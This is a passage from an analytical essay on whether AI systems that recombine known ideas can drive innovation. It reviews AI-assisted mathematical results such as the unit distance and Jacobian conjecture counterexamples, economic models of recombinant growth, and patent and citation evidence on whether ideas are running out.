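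People supplied the problem, as part of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was using to test the model. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and had no special training in mathematics. It generated the mathematical argument in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with the help of a coding assistant. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. That version is 14,831 lines long and assumes two theorems from earlier work. A separate Lean version assumes the same two theorems.

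The nine disagree somewhat about how original the proof is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. He guesses the full list would be fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's solution. But she sees no particular reason why anyone would have assembled such a group.

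These judgements are compatible, because an idea can be ingenious even if a few hints would have led an expert to it. The result is interpolative by the working definition, since Erdős had stated the problem and said what would settle it, and specialists could keep using the same concepts afterwards. Bloom adds that the construction introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

A second system later reached a construction with the same central structure. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes running many AI agents on the problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The agents produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. The researchers already knew the conjecture was false when they chose the problem, so the discovery was not wholly independent. But it suggests that the first result was more than a lucky run by one company's model.

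### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he said he had found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that send each point to another point according to polynomial formulas. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together cannot land on the same point. The conjecture was that two distant points cannot do so either. Alpöge's map sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates, where u = 1 + xy:

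- u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which readers can check by hand.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. Each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 adjustable coefficients. A brute-force search would therefore have been very unlikely to succeed.

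Within days, mathematicians had found an explanation in terms of multiplying polynomials. A cubic polynomial with three different roots is the product of three linear factors, which can be grouped into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, so three different pairs have the same product. If the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, the only way to change them slightly without changing their product is to multiply one by a number and divide the other by it. An extra condition on the coefficients rules this out, so nearby pairs always have different products, but some distant pairs have the same product. A counterexample needs this combination, and the remaining work is to reduce the construction to three dimensions. The algebra is standard, although Tao still lacked a fully satisfying reason why the last step works. The explanation came afterwards and does not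 show how Claude arrived at the formulas.

Claude's share of the discovery is also less clear than in the unit distance case. According to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem, and Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of question. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes the announcement as crediting Claude with "work leading to the map".

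There is little doubt that the counterexample is correct. A check in Lean confirmed it within a day, and Ramos and colleagues verified it separately in another proof checker, Isabelle/HOL. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) turned the AI's isolated example into a general method that covers every higher dimension. He credits himself with the main idea and Claude with help on the proofs and the writing.

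### Success rates on problems chosen in advance

Famous successes are poor evidence of how often AI systems succeed, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely the ones they fail on. They also often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. To measure success rates more fairly, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose answer would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

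Five models each had one attempt at writing a proof or disproof of each of the 68 conjectures that Lean would accept, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it settled three more. The table covers all of its attempts at these five conjectures.

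| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are close to two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Prime factors of products of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Branching patterns inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

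Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 when he was 18, is probably the oldest of his open problems. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, in which no two different selections of numbers have the same sum. The largest number in the second set is slightly smaller than in the first. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be made as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

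The three proofs matter because Gowers had distinguished in May between finding a counterexample and proving a conjecture. He was relieved that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He thought a proof would have required a major new idea. GPT-6 Astra's result on problem 74 also goes beyond finding an example. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that a certain kind of network existed, and the model proved that none does, which required an argument about every possible case.

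Current systems can therefore prove general statements as well as find counterexamples. It is harder to say whether their proofs contain major new ideas. The argument for problem 74 is elementary, and experts have not yet studied the five solutions closely. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famously difficult problem, and that experts can need some time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

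GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, two to five for each, and settled none of them. Computing for all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five successes. These results may understate the model's mathematical ability, since it could find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

AI systems did much better in another trial that Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published, and expert referees graded the systems' proofs, which were written in ordinary language. On seven of the problems, at least one of the four systems received a passing grade. The two trials differ in more than the difficulty of their problems, but together they suggest that current systems can solve many problems that specialists can solve with a short proof, and only a few of those that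 specialists have failed to solve for decades.

### Solving problems and posing them

In all these cases, a person had already stated the problem. Many mathematicians think that posing problems is the harder part of research. Daniel Litt, another of the nine who studied the unit distance proof, says that in his own work, discovering the right intermediate statements is often harder than proving them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London points out that famous conjectures carry the names of the people who posed them. He told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions, formulating definitions and building theories.

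Solving a hard problem also involves posing smaller ones. In its written reasoning, the unit distance model suggested that the enormous degree of some algebraic examples might be "a source of possible counterexamples". It then had to work out which number systems would work. Anthropic reports a case in which the person specified even less. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. Anthropic says the result builds on important earlier work. In both cases the model chose its own intermediate goals, but a person supplied the question.

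This record is limited partly because developers prefer to test AI systems on problems whose answers they can check. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a new definition is worth having. The mathematical results also don't test the ability Hassabis has in mind, which is finding new concepts that describe the physical world. Current systems have therefore not been shown to originate concepts, but the evidence doesn't establish premise 1's stronger claim that they cannot.

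The solution to an old problem could still contain a new concept. Gowers gives the example of Larry Guth and Nets Katz, who solved a close relative of the unit distance problem with tools that nobody had expected to see in that field. Mathematicians then used the same tools to solve many other problems. AI-generated proofs could be judged by whether mathematicians adopt ideas from them and start asking questions that they could not have asked before. The results are only months old, so it is too early to tell whether this will happen.

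## How combining known ideas produces growth

The main theoretical support for premise 2, that much valuable innovation needs no new concept, comes from economic models in which every new idea is a combination of old ones. This view goes back at least to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought new combinations of existing ingredients drive economic development. Teng, an economist at Yale, gives software and drug discovery as modern examples. Developers build applications from reusable code libraries, and chemists look for drugs by varying and recombining known chemical structures.

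### Weitzman's model

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares invention to plant breeding at an agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing varieties to make new ones and can then cross those. One of its examples, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* retells, is Thomas Edison's electric lighting network. Edison said the idea came from combining his light bulb with the existing gas distribution system.

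Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the mechanism. In its simplest form, with ideas combining in pairs, it works as follows:

1. A stock of *A* ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs. When the stock grows, *H* new pairs appear.
2. Society spends a share *s* of its output *Y* on research and development, so each new pair receives sY/H.
3. A pair becomes a useful idea with a probability that depends on this spending. The probability is zero without any spending and rises with it, but each extra dollar adds no more than the one before.
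4. The successful pairs join the stock, where they raise output and form new pairs.

While ideas are few, society can afford to test every pair properly, and the number of pairs limits growth. But doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and output does not grow that fast. Spending per pair therefore shrinks towards zero. For very small amounts, the probability of success is roughly proportional to spending, so it equals k × sY/H for some constant *k*. The number of new ideas is then

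H × k × sY/H = k × s × Y

Society now has far more possible combinations than it can examine, so the number of new ideas depends only on how much it spends on examining them. Since that spending is a fixed share of output, and new ideas raise output, the economy settles into growth at a constant percentage rate. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by generating ideas than by turning the many potential ideas into usable ones.

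Growth is not guaranteed, however. In Tsur and Zemel's model, people choose how much to spend on research instead of spending a fixed share. The economy stagnates if research pays too little to make people postpone consumption, or if the economy starts with too little capital.

### Testing capacity and the success rate

The earlier example, in which 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs and 1 per cent of those pairs succeed, also shows how much testing capacity matters. A society that could test every new pair each year would have about 600 ideas after four years, 2,000 after five and 21,000 after six.

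Suppose instead that the society can test only 1,000 pairs a year. It gains 10 ideas a year and has 200 after ten years, while its backlog of untested pairs doubles from 4,950 to 9,900. A society that can test 10,000 pairs a year runs out of pairs to test in each of the first two years, so it gains only 50 and then 62 ideas. After that it gains 100 a year. In both societies the percentage growth rate eventually falls, because the yearly gain stays the same while the stock of ideas grows. Steady percentage growth requires testing capacity to grow too, so it matters that Weitzman tied research spending to output.

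The success rate might also fall as the stock of ideas grows. The table compares a constant rate of 1 per cent with a rate of one in 100 when there are 100 ideas, one in 200 when there are 200, and so on.

| Tests per year | Ideas after ten years, constant success rate | Ideas after ten years, falling success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 175 |
| 10,000 | about 1,010 | about 430 |

With a constant success rate, ten times the testing capacity produces about nine times as many new ideas. With the falling rate, it produces a little over four times as many, and in each of the first eight years the larger society could run more tests than it has untested pairs. A new idea can pair with every existing one, so when there are *A* ideas, each success creates about *A* new pairs. If one test in *A* succeeds, each test creates about one new pair on average, just enough to replace the pair tested.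 If the success rate fell faster than this, the supply of untested pairs would shrink.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that growth can continue even as each new combination of ideas becomes much less likely to be an improvement. Suppose the quality of each combination is a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one new combination in six beats a technology that scores 1, but only about one in 3.5 million beats a technology that scores 5. However, *n* ideas can form 2^n combinations of all sizes, and the best of that many draws scores roughly 1.2 × √n. Quadrupling the number of ideas therefore doubles the best score. If the number of ideas grows at a constant percentage rate, the quality of the best technology also grows at a constant percentage rate.

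This result depends on finding the best combination without paying to test all the others. Just 100 ideas can be combined in about 10^30 ways. If every test cost money, the search would become unaffordable and progress would slow.

### A combinatorial model of economic history

Weitzman's inventors choose what to combine and pay for research. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, assume only that people tinker with the goods around them. Sometimes they improve a single good, such as an axe, and sometimes they join several, as the inventors of the aeroplane joined a glider to an internal combustion engine. If *M* is the number of different types of goods, the increase in *M* over one period is

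P × [α₁M + α₂C(M, 2) + α₃C(M, 3) + α₄C(M, 4)]

Here C(M, 2) is the number of pairs of goods, C(M, 3) the number of sets of three, and so on. The chance that a given pair produces a useful new good in that period is P × α₂. Larger combinations are no more likely to succeed than smaller ones, and Koppl and colleagues ignore combinations of more than four goods.

A version with only pairs shows why such a process stays flat for a long time and then rises suddenly. Suppose there are 100 goods and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a new good each year. A new good then appears about once in 200 years, and the number of goods takes about 10,000 years to double. With 200 goods there are about four times as many pairs, so the next doubling takes only about 5,000 years, even though it requires twice as many new goods. The one after that takes about 2,500. Because each doubling takes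 half as long as the last, the later ones all happen close together, about 20,000 years after the start. Larger combinations make the rise steeper. If sets of four produce most of the new goods, each doubling takes about an eighth as long as the one before.

Nothing about the society has to change just before the takeoff. Koppl and colleagues infer that something like the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen eventually, though its time and place were largely accidental. They accept that rulers and thieves can discourage invention, and retell a Roman story in which the emperor kills a craftsman for making unbreakable glass. In the model, such discouragement lowers *P*, which delays the takeoff but doesn't prevent it.

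The takeoff is certain only under strong assumptions about which combinations work. The model assumes that a combination's chance of success depends only on how many goods it contains, and that this chance does not fall as people use up the easy combinations. Every combination also gets a new chance in each period, even if it has failed many times or has already produced a good. If people could test each pair of ideas only once, and exactly 1 per cent succeeded, a society that started with 50 ideas would run out of untested pairs at about 90 ideas and never take off. The model also assumes that old goods remain as useful for invention as new ones. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) relaxes that assumption by making older inventions less likely to contribute to new ones.

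Koppl and colleagues can reproduce the path of world output from AD 1 to 2015, but this is weak evidence for their explanation. They chose parameters that fit the path and took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it from the model. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) points out that population growth is a simple alternative explanation for the shape of the curve. Another is that some change in the world economy raised the rate of invention over one or two centuries. The equation also doesn't distinguish major inventions, such as the steam engine, from minor ones, such as a better axe handle. It would fit equally well if some of the combinations had required a conceptual breakthrough, so it can show at most that a takeoff without one is possible.

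Extrapolating such curves is riskier than fitting them to past data. Koppl and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade.

### AI as a predictor of useful combinations

If testing capacity is the limit, AI can help by making tests cheaper or by choosing better what to test. *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, by the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, focuses on choosing better. In the example with 1,000 tests a year, a system that picked pairs with a 5 per cent chance of success would raise the yearly gain from 10 ideas to 50, the same gain as having five times the testing capacity. Even a perfect predictor could not yield more than 1,000 ideas a year, because each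 idea would still need a test. In the first year, it would find only the 50 or so useful pairs that exist.

The three economists' own model starts with a researcher who has access to *n* ideas and can therefore form Z = 2^n combinations. The number of discoveries is proportional to

(Z^θ − 1)/θ

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well researchers can search among the combinations. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches the natural logarithm of *Z*, which is proportional to *n*. Raising *n* from 10 to 20 increases the number of combinations from 1,024 to about a million. If θ is zero, this only doubles the number of discoveries. If θ is 0.5, it multiplies them by 33.

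In the model, AI can raise *n* or θ. A tool that finds relevant papers raises *n* by giving researchers access to more of what others know. Without such help, the share of all knowledge that each researcher can reach shrinks as the total grows. A system that predicts which molecules might make good drugs raises θ. Better access to knowledge has a growth effect, but better prediction has only a level effect, because the economists assume that θ falls back towards zero as the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any AI system.

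That assumption largely determines the answer. If θ settled at any positive value, the growth rate would eventually rise without limit. The economists say they like their assumption because unlimited acceleration would mean "the breakdown of any reasonable growth model". This is a sensible reason for economists to prefer the assumption, but it is not evidence about how well future AI systems will search.

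In a later working paper, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treat innovation as a search with several costly stages and find that better predictions from AI can raise or lower the demand for tests, depending on the type of innovation. A pharmaceutical company with better predictions might need fewer trials to find one good drug, or it might find that many more candidates are worth a trial.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides the search into choosing a question, finding an idea, generating designs and testing them. He thinks AI is currently strongest at generating designs, such as choosing among some 10^60 drug-like molecules or arranging a chip's circuits in hours instead of months. He says AI interpolates well where data are plentiful, but people still have to extrapolate where data are scarce and make the creative guesses that Zahavy calls abduction. Most of the gains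 he describes would therefore come from interpolative innovation. Testing would still limit progress in some fields, such as drug development, where clinical trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug.

AI could also change which combinations people try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* presents a model in which AI makes it easier for firms to combine ideas from distant fields, but also helps rivals replace their products sooner. Under some conditions, firms first try more combinations of distant ideas, then return to combining closely related ones, which pay off more reliably, as AI takes over more research tasks. Some evidence already points towards narrower research. Oettl reports Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million natural-science papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank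 by 4.6 per cent. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, so AI may not account for the whole difference in output.

### Evidence from patents

The models show what would happen if invention were recombination. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses US patents from 1790 to 2010 to estimate how much of invention is recombination. Patent examiners describe what is new in each invention using about 161,000 codes, each standing for a technology. Seventy-seven per cent of the patents had at least two codes. The share with only one has fallen from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent.

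About 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination of technology codes that no earlier patent had used, and the rest refined an existing combination. This ratio hardly changed in almost two centuries. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while patents and new combinations kept increasing. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion possible pairs, so inventors have plenty left to try, though many of these pairs would be useless.

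These figures partly reflect how the patent office builds its categories. Examiners add a code only when the existing ones cannot describe an invention, so the system tends to record new technologies as combinations of old ones. When examiners add a code, the office also reclassifies every earlier patent that fits it. A code created in 1950 can therefore appear in the data as a technology from 1860, which could exaggerate the slowdown after 1870.

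A code can also hide a major discovery. One code that Youn and colleagues give as an example covers measurement and testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin. Physicists found the first of these materials in 1986. A patent that combines this code with an older one counts as recombination, even though somebody had to discover the materials first.

Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues found a less steady pattern. Their study of more than 1.6 million US patents, *Inventing modern invention*, reports a surge in new combinations between 1920 and 1950. Both findings could be true if the number of patents also rose, or if the two teams counted combinations differently.

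Patent counts also cannot refute Wolf's objection that a few paradigm shifts account for most scientific progress. Nobody can patent a theory such as general relativity, and a trivial patent counts as much as an important one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises a 2015 study by Kaplan and Vakili, which found that patents that opened new topics tended to come from searching within a narrow field, while economically valuable patents tended to combine novelty with a broader range of knowledge. This gives premise 2 some support, but it also suggests that new topics do not usually start by joining distant fields.

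### Evidence from scientific papers

Brian Uzzi and his colleagues looked for recombination in science by examining which journals each paper cites together. Two physics journals often appear in the same reference list, but a physics journal rarely appears with a journal of medieval history. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, they found in 2013 that high-impact papers tend to mix familiar and unfamiliar knowledge from earlier work.

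This is evidence that unusual combinations can be valuable when a paper mostly builds on familiar work. It cannot show how much of science is recombination, because almost all papers, including those that introduce new concepts, cite earlier work. A paper can cite two journals without combining ideas from them, and citations measure the attention a paper receives, not whether it displaces established ideas or improves anyone's life.

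The information scientist Don Swanson gave a more direct demonstration in 1986. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others had reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold, tend to have more viscous blood and platelets that clump more easily. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had the syndrome on its own, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease.

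Swanson's proposal is interpolative by the working definition, since doctors already had every concept it used and knew what would count as a successful treatment. He found it by reading published papers, which a language model can do on a far larger scale. But the case is famous because it worked, so we can't tell from it how many other pairs of findings someone would have to check before finding another like it, or how many of those would need a trial to rule out.

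## Whether recombination runs out without new concepts

Nobody knows how many useful pairs of findings like Swanson's are left in the medical literature, or in the rest of science. Premise 3 is that the supply of innovations that need no new concept will not run out soon. Weitzman's model makes this look plausible, because every discovery in it adds material for further ones.

### The exhaustion argument

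People who doubt premise 3 can argue that recombination depends on concepts it does not produce. A new concept opens a field. Researchers then combine and extend the ideas in it, and they tend to find the best results first. Economists call this "fishing out", since whoever fishes a pond first catches the biggest fish. If AI systems cannot originate concepts, they cannot open new fields, and faster recombination only exhausts the existing ones sooner.

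Plant breeding, Weitzman's own comparison, shows how this could happen. Breeders who cross maize plants can combine only the genes that maize and its close relatives already carry. However quickly they work, they will never obtain the gene a soil bacterium uses to make an insecticide. Biologists later learned that DNA carries hereditary instructions and that almost all organisms use the same genetic code. They could then move the bacterium's gene into maize.

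Even if the argument is right, it does not rule out a very large one-time rise in output. If known concepts contain enough useful combinations for another century of growth at 2 per cent a year, AI that used them up in a decade would raise output about sevenfold. Running out of combinations weakens the case for civilisational change only if few useful ones remain.

The dispute over whether recombination will run out is about how many of the untested combinations are valuable. People who think recombination will run out can therefore accept the usual reply, which is that the supply of untested combinations is enormous, as the billions of possible pairs of patent codes suggest.

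In a simple model, one extra idea at the start can determine whether recombination runs out. If a society can test each pair of ideas only once, and 1 per cent of pairs produce a new idea, a society that starts with 50 ideas stalls at about 90, while one that starts with 51 never runs out of untested pairs. Once a society has about 100 ideas, each new idea forms about 100 new pairs, one of which succeeds on average, so each discovery leads to another. The first society stalls just before that point, and the second gets past it. If only one pair in a thousand succeeded, a society would need to start with about 501 ideas to avoid stalling.

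In the same calculation, a single new idea from outside would restart growth in the society that stalled at 90 ideas, and that growth would never stop. But a society that started with 40 ideas would stall at about 55, and one idea from outside would take it only to 57. New concepts could therefore matter a great deal or very little, depending on a success rate that nobody has measured for real ideas.

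### The falling productivity of research

The most widely cited evidence of exhaustion comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who asked in 2020 whether ideas are getting harder to find. They divided the growth rate of total factor productivity by the number of researchers and found that this ratio, which they call research productivity, halves about every thirteen years in the United States. The country therefore has to double its research effort every thirteen years to keep productivity growing at the same rate. They also found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the thirteen-year figure but adds that language models have recently raised research productivity.

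Research productivity can fall in this sense without the supply of ideas running out. If a society runs the same number of tests each year and gains ten ideas from them, its stock of ideas grows by 10 per cent when it has 100 ideas but by 5 per cent when it has 200. Its research productivity has halved, although its tests succeed as often as before. Bloom and his colleagues also studied a period in which scientists produced new concepts, so their figures cannot show how research would have gone without any.

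Whether AI could make up for the decline in research productivity depends on what causes the decline. If productivity halved every thirteen years no matter how much research was done, AI that multiplied research effort by ten would offset about 43 years of decline. But if productivity falls with each discovery, faster research would also make it fall faster, as the exhaustion argument predicts.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

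Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents were becoming less disruptive. They measured this by what later papers cite. Some cite only the paper in question, some cite both it and the works in its reference list, and some cite only those earlier works. The disruption index is

D = (only the paper − both) / (only the paper + both + only its references)

If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references, *D* is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 means the paper has replaced the work it built on. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) give the example of James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix, which scores 0.96. The draft human genome of 2001 scores −0.005, because later papers usually cite it together with earlier work.

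Critics think changes in citation habits explain much of the decline. Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite older works alongside a new one, which lowers *D* even if the new paper is just as original. Vincent Holst and his colleagues also pointed out that a paper scores the maximum of 1 if the database is missing its reference list, and argued that such errors are more common among older papers. Park and his co-authors replied that the decline remains after they allow for this.

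In any case, the decline would not necessarily mean fewer breakthroughs. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the number of papers grew enormously. This could mean that new concepts arrive at a steady rate and most of the growth in science has been in filling in and extending them. The finding does not support the idea that more recombination automatically produces more breakthroughs.

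### Unusual combinations and displaced ideas

Li and colleagues tested that idea more directly, by asking whether papers that combine knowledge in unusual ways are also the ones that displace earlier ideas. Their collection contains 49 million works, and they concentrated on the 40 million published between 1960 and 2024 with good records. They used the method of Uzzi and his colleagues to measure how unusual each paper's sources are. For every pair of journals in a reference list, they counted how often papers cite the two together and compared this with what would happen if references were shuffled at random:

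z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count

A strongly negative *z* means that papers rarely cite the two journals together. A paper's *atypicality* is the negative of the tenth-percentile *z* among its journal pairs, so it reflects the paper's more unusual combinations.

Papers with higher atypicality tended to be less disruptive, and this held across fields, periods and team sizes. Li and colleagues also compared 3,382 published articles with their preprints, which had appeared two and a half years earlier on average. Revision tended to add references from other fields and to reduce disruption.

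Reference lists could explain part of this, because they affect both measures. One article in the comparison had 18 references as a preprint and 33 when a journal published it. If the added references come from other fields, atypicality goes up. Disruption tends to go down, because later papers that cite the article have more of its references to cite as well. Comparing versions is appealing because the main idea usually stays the same, but that also means the differences may reflect citation practices more than where new ideas come from. The kind of paper could matter too, since a survey of several fields cites widely and seldom replaces earlier work.

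The result also depends on how one measures novelty. In 2022, Lin, Evans and Wu studied 35 million papers and found that atypical papers were *more* disruptive. They used each paper's median *z*, whereas the newer study by Li and colleagues uses the tenth percentile because Uzzi's team had treated the median as a measure of conventionality. That is a fair reason, but a relationship that changes sign with the choice of percentile is weak evidence for a general theory of discovery.

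Scientists interviewed about landmark breakthroughs named ten, all of which had displaced a dominant idea in their own field. But the interviewers had asked for work that broke with previous theories, methods or findings, so most of the examples were likely to have displaced one of these.

Even if the correlation is sound, it counts only against combinations of *distant* ideas. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation cited seven standard works of mathematics and logic, so it would score very low on atypicality. One could still say that Turing combined ideas from within a single field. Displacement also doesn't require a new concept. Li and colleagues' examples include the transformer, which replaced an older network design called long short-term memory. Researchers already knew what they wanted such a network to do and how to measure its success, so the transformer is interpolative by the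 working definition.

Their explanation of why good combinations might be rare bears most on premise 3. An idea can replace another only if it does the same job better, and science is organised around a small number of basic questions. Combining a candle with a light bulb, for example, gains nothing. The number of combinations can therefore grow much faster than the number of jobs for them to do. This argument is more convincing for scientific theories than for products. Li and colleagues doubt that a combined microwave and television would replace either, but mobile phones with cameras replaced most compact cameras.

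### Exhaustion after breakthroughs in AI research

If the exhaustion argument is right, the number of active ideas in a field should rise after a breakthrough and then fall. Lu and colleagues report such a pattern in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treat each noun in the abstracts as an idea, count it as active once at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and count it as dead after three years below that level. They look at three breakthroughs: the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and the large language models that followed.

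Each breakthrough raised the number of ideas the field could apparently sustain. But the number of active ideas later fell slightly below this ceiling after AlexNet, and far below it after the transformer. The number of active ideas has already started to bend downwards in the period of language models, although Lu and colleagues say they need more years of data to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold and after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules.

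They think the exhaustion happens because a successful approach draws researchers away from alternatives that might have contributed to the next breakthrough, not because the space of ideas itself is running out. They measured how unevenly papers are spread across keywords with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords get equal attention and approaches 1 if one keyword gets it all. It had been stable for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. Of about 919,000 moves by researchers between subfields, 54 per cent were into AI. If this explanation is right, funders and journals could slow the exhaustion by supporting less popular approaches.

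Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, however. A field that agrees on a common vocabulary will use fewer nouns, and an old word such as "attention" can acquire an important new meaning without adding to the count. The curve that Lu and colleagues fitted also includes a term for decline, so it can describe a fall without showing that one had to happen. Whatever happened to the vocabulary, the field's products became much more useful between the transformer and 2022, a period that included GPT-3.

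These cycles also cast doubt on the first step of the exhaustion argument, that only a new concept can open a field. AlphaFold and the transformer were both interpolative. If a wave of new ideas followed each of them, then at least some innovations that open fields need no conceptual breakthrough.

### Gans's models of AI that can only interpolate

Most of the evidence so far comes from research done by people. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, the economist Gans (2025) asks how scientists' work would change if AI could fill gaps between known results but not go beyond them. In his example, doctors know a drug's effects at doses of 10 and 50 milligrams, and the AI can predict the effect of 30 milligrams but not of 100.

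In the model, every question is a point on a line, with similar questions close together. Answers vary randomly along the line, so a known answer is a good guide to nearby questions and a poor guide to distant ones. For a question at distance *d* from one end of a gap of width *X*, the uncertainty, measured as a variance, is

d(X − d)/X

The variance of an estimate is highest in the middle of the gap, where it equals X/4. People act on an estimate only if its variance is no more than some limit *q*, so they can act on estimates throughout the gap only if *X* is at most 4*q*.

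Suppose *q* is 1 and the gap is 6 wide. At the midpoint the variance is 3 × 3/6, or 1.5, which is too high to act on. Only questions within about 1.3 of either end are usable. If a scientist discovers the answer at the midpoint, the gap splits into two of width 3. The variance in each is never above 0.75, so every question in the original gap becomes usable.

Gans then adds an AI system that gives perfect answers between any two known points no further apart than its *range*. With a range of 3, it is useless in the gap of 6 but can answer every question once the scientist has filled in the midpoint. If a perfect answer is worth 1 and an estimate is worth 1 − variance/q, answers across the whole gap are worth a total of about 1.2 before the discovery, 3 after it, and 6 with both the discovery and the AI. In this example, the AI more than doubles the gain from the discovery, although it adds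 nothing on its own.

This changes how far beyond existing knowledge scientists want to go. Without AI, a discovery at distance *d* beyond the last known point is worth d − d²/(6q), over the distances that matter here. If the AI can bridge the new gap, it is worth the full *d*. The table shows the best distance when *q* is 1 and research costs almost nothing.

| Range of the AI | Distance scientists choose | Value of the discovery |
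|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Scientists ignore an AI with a range of 1, because a discovery close enough for it to use would be worth only 1. With a range of 2, they choose less novel questions than before so that the AI can fill the gap. With a range of 5, they choose more novel ones. As AI improves, research can therefore become less novel before it becomes more novel, although the initial decline disappears if research is expensive enough. Gans does not regard the less novel research as a loss, since the discoveries are more useful. In another version of the paper, he also considers AI that scientists use in their own research, and finds that it encourages them to consolidate established fields.

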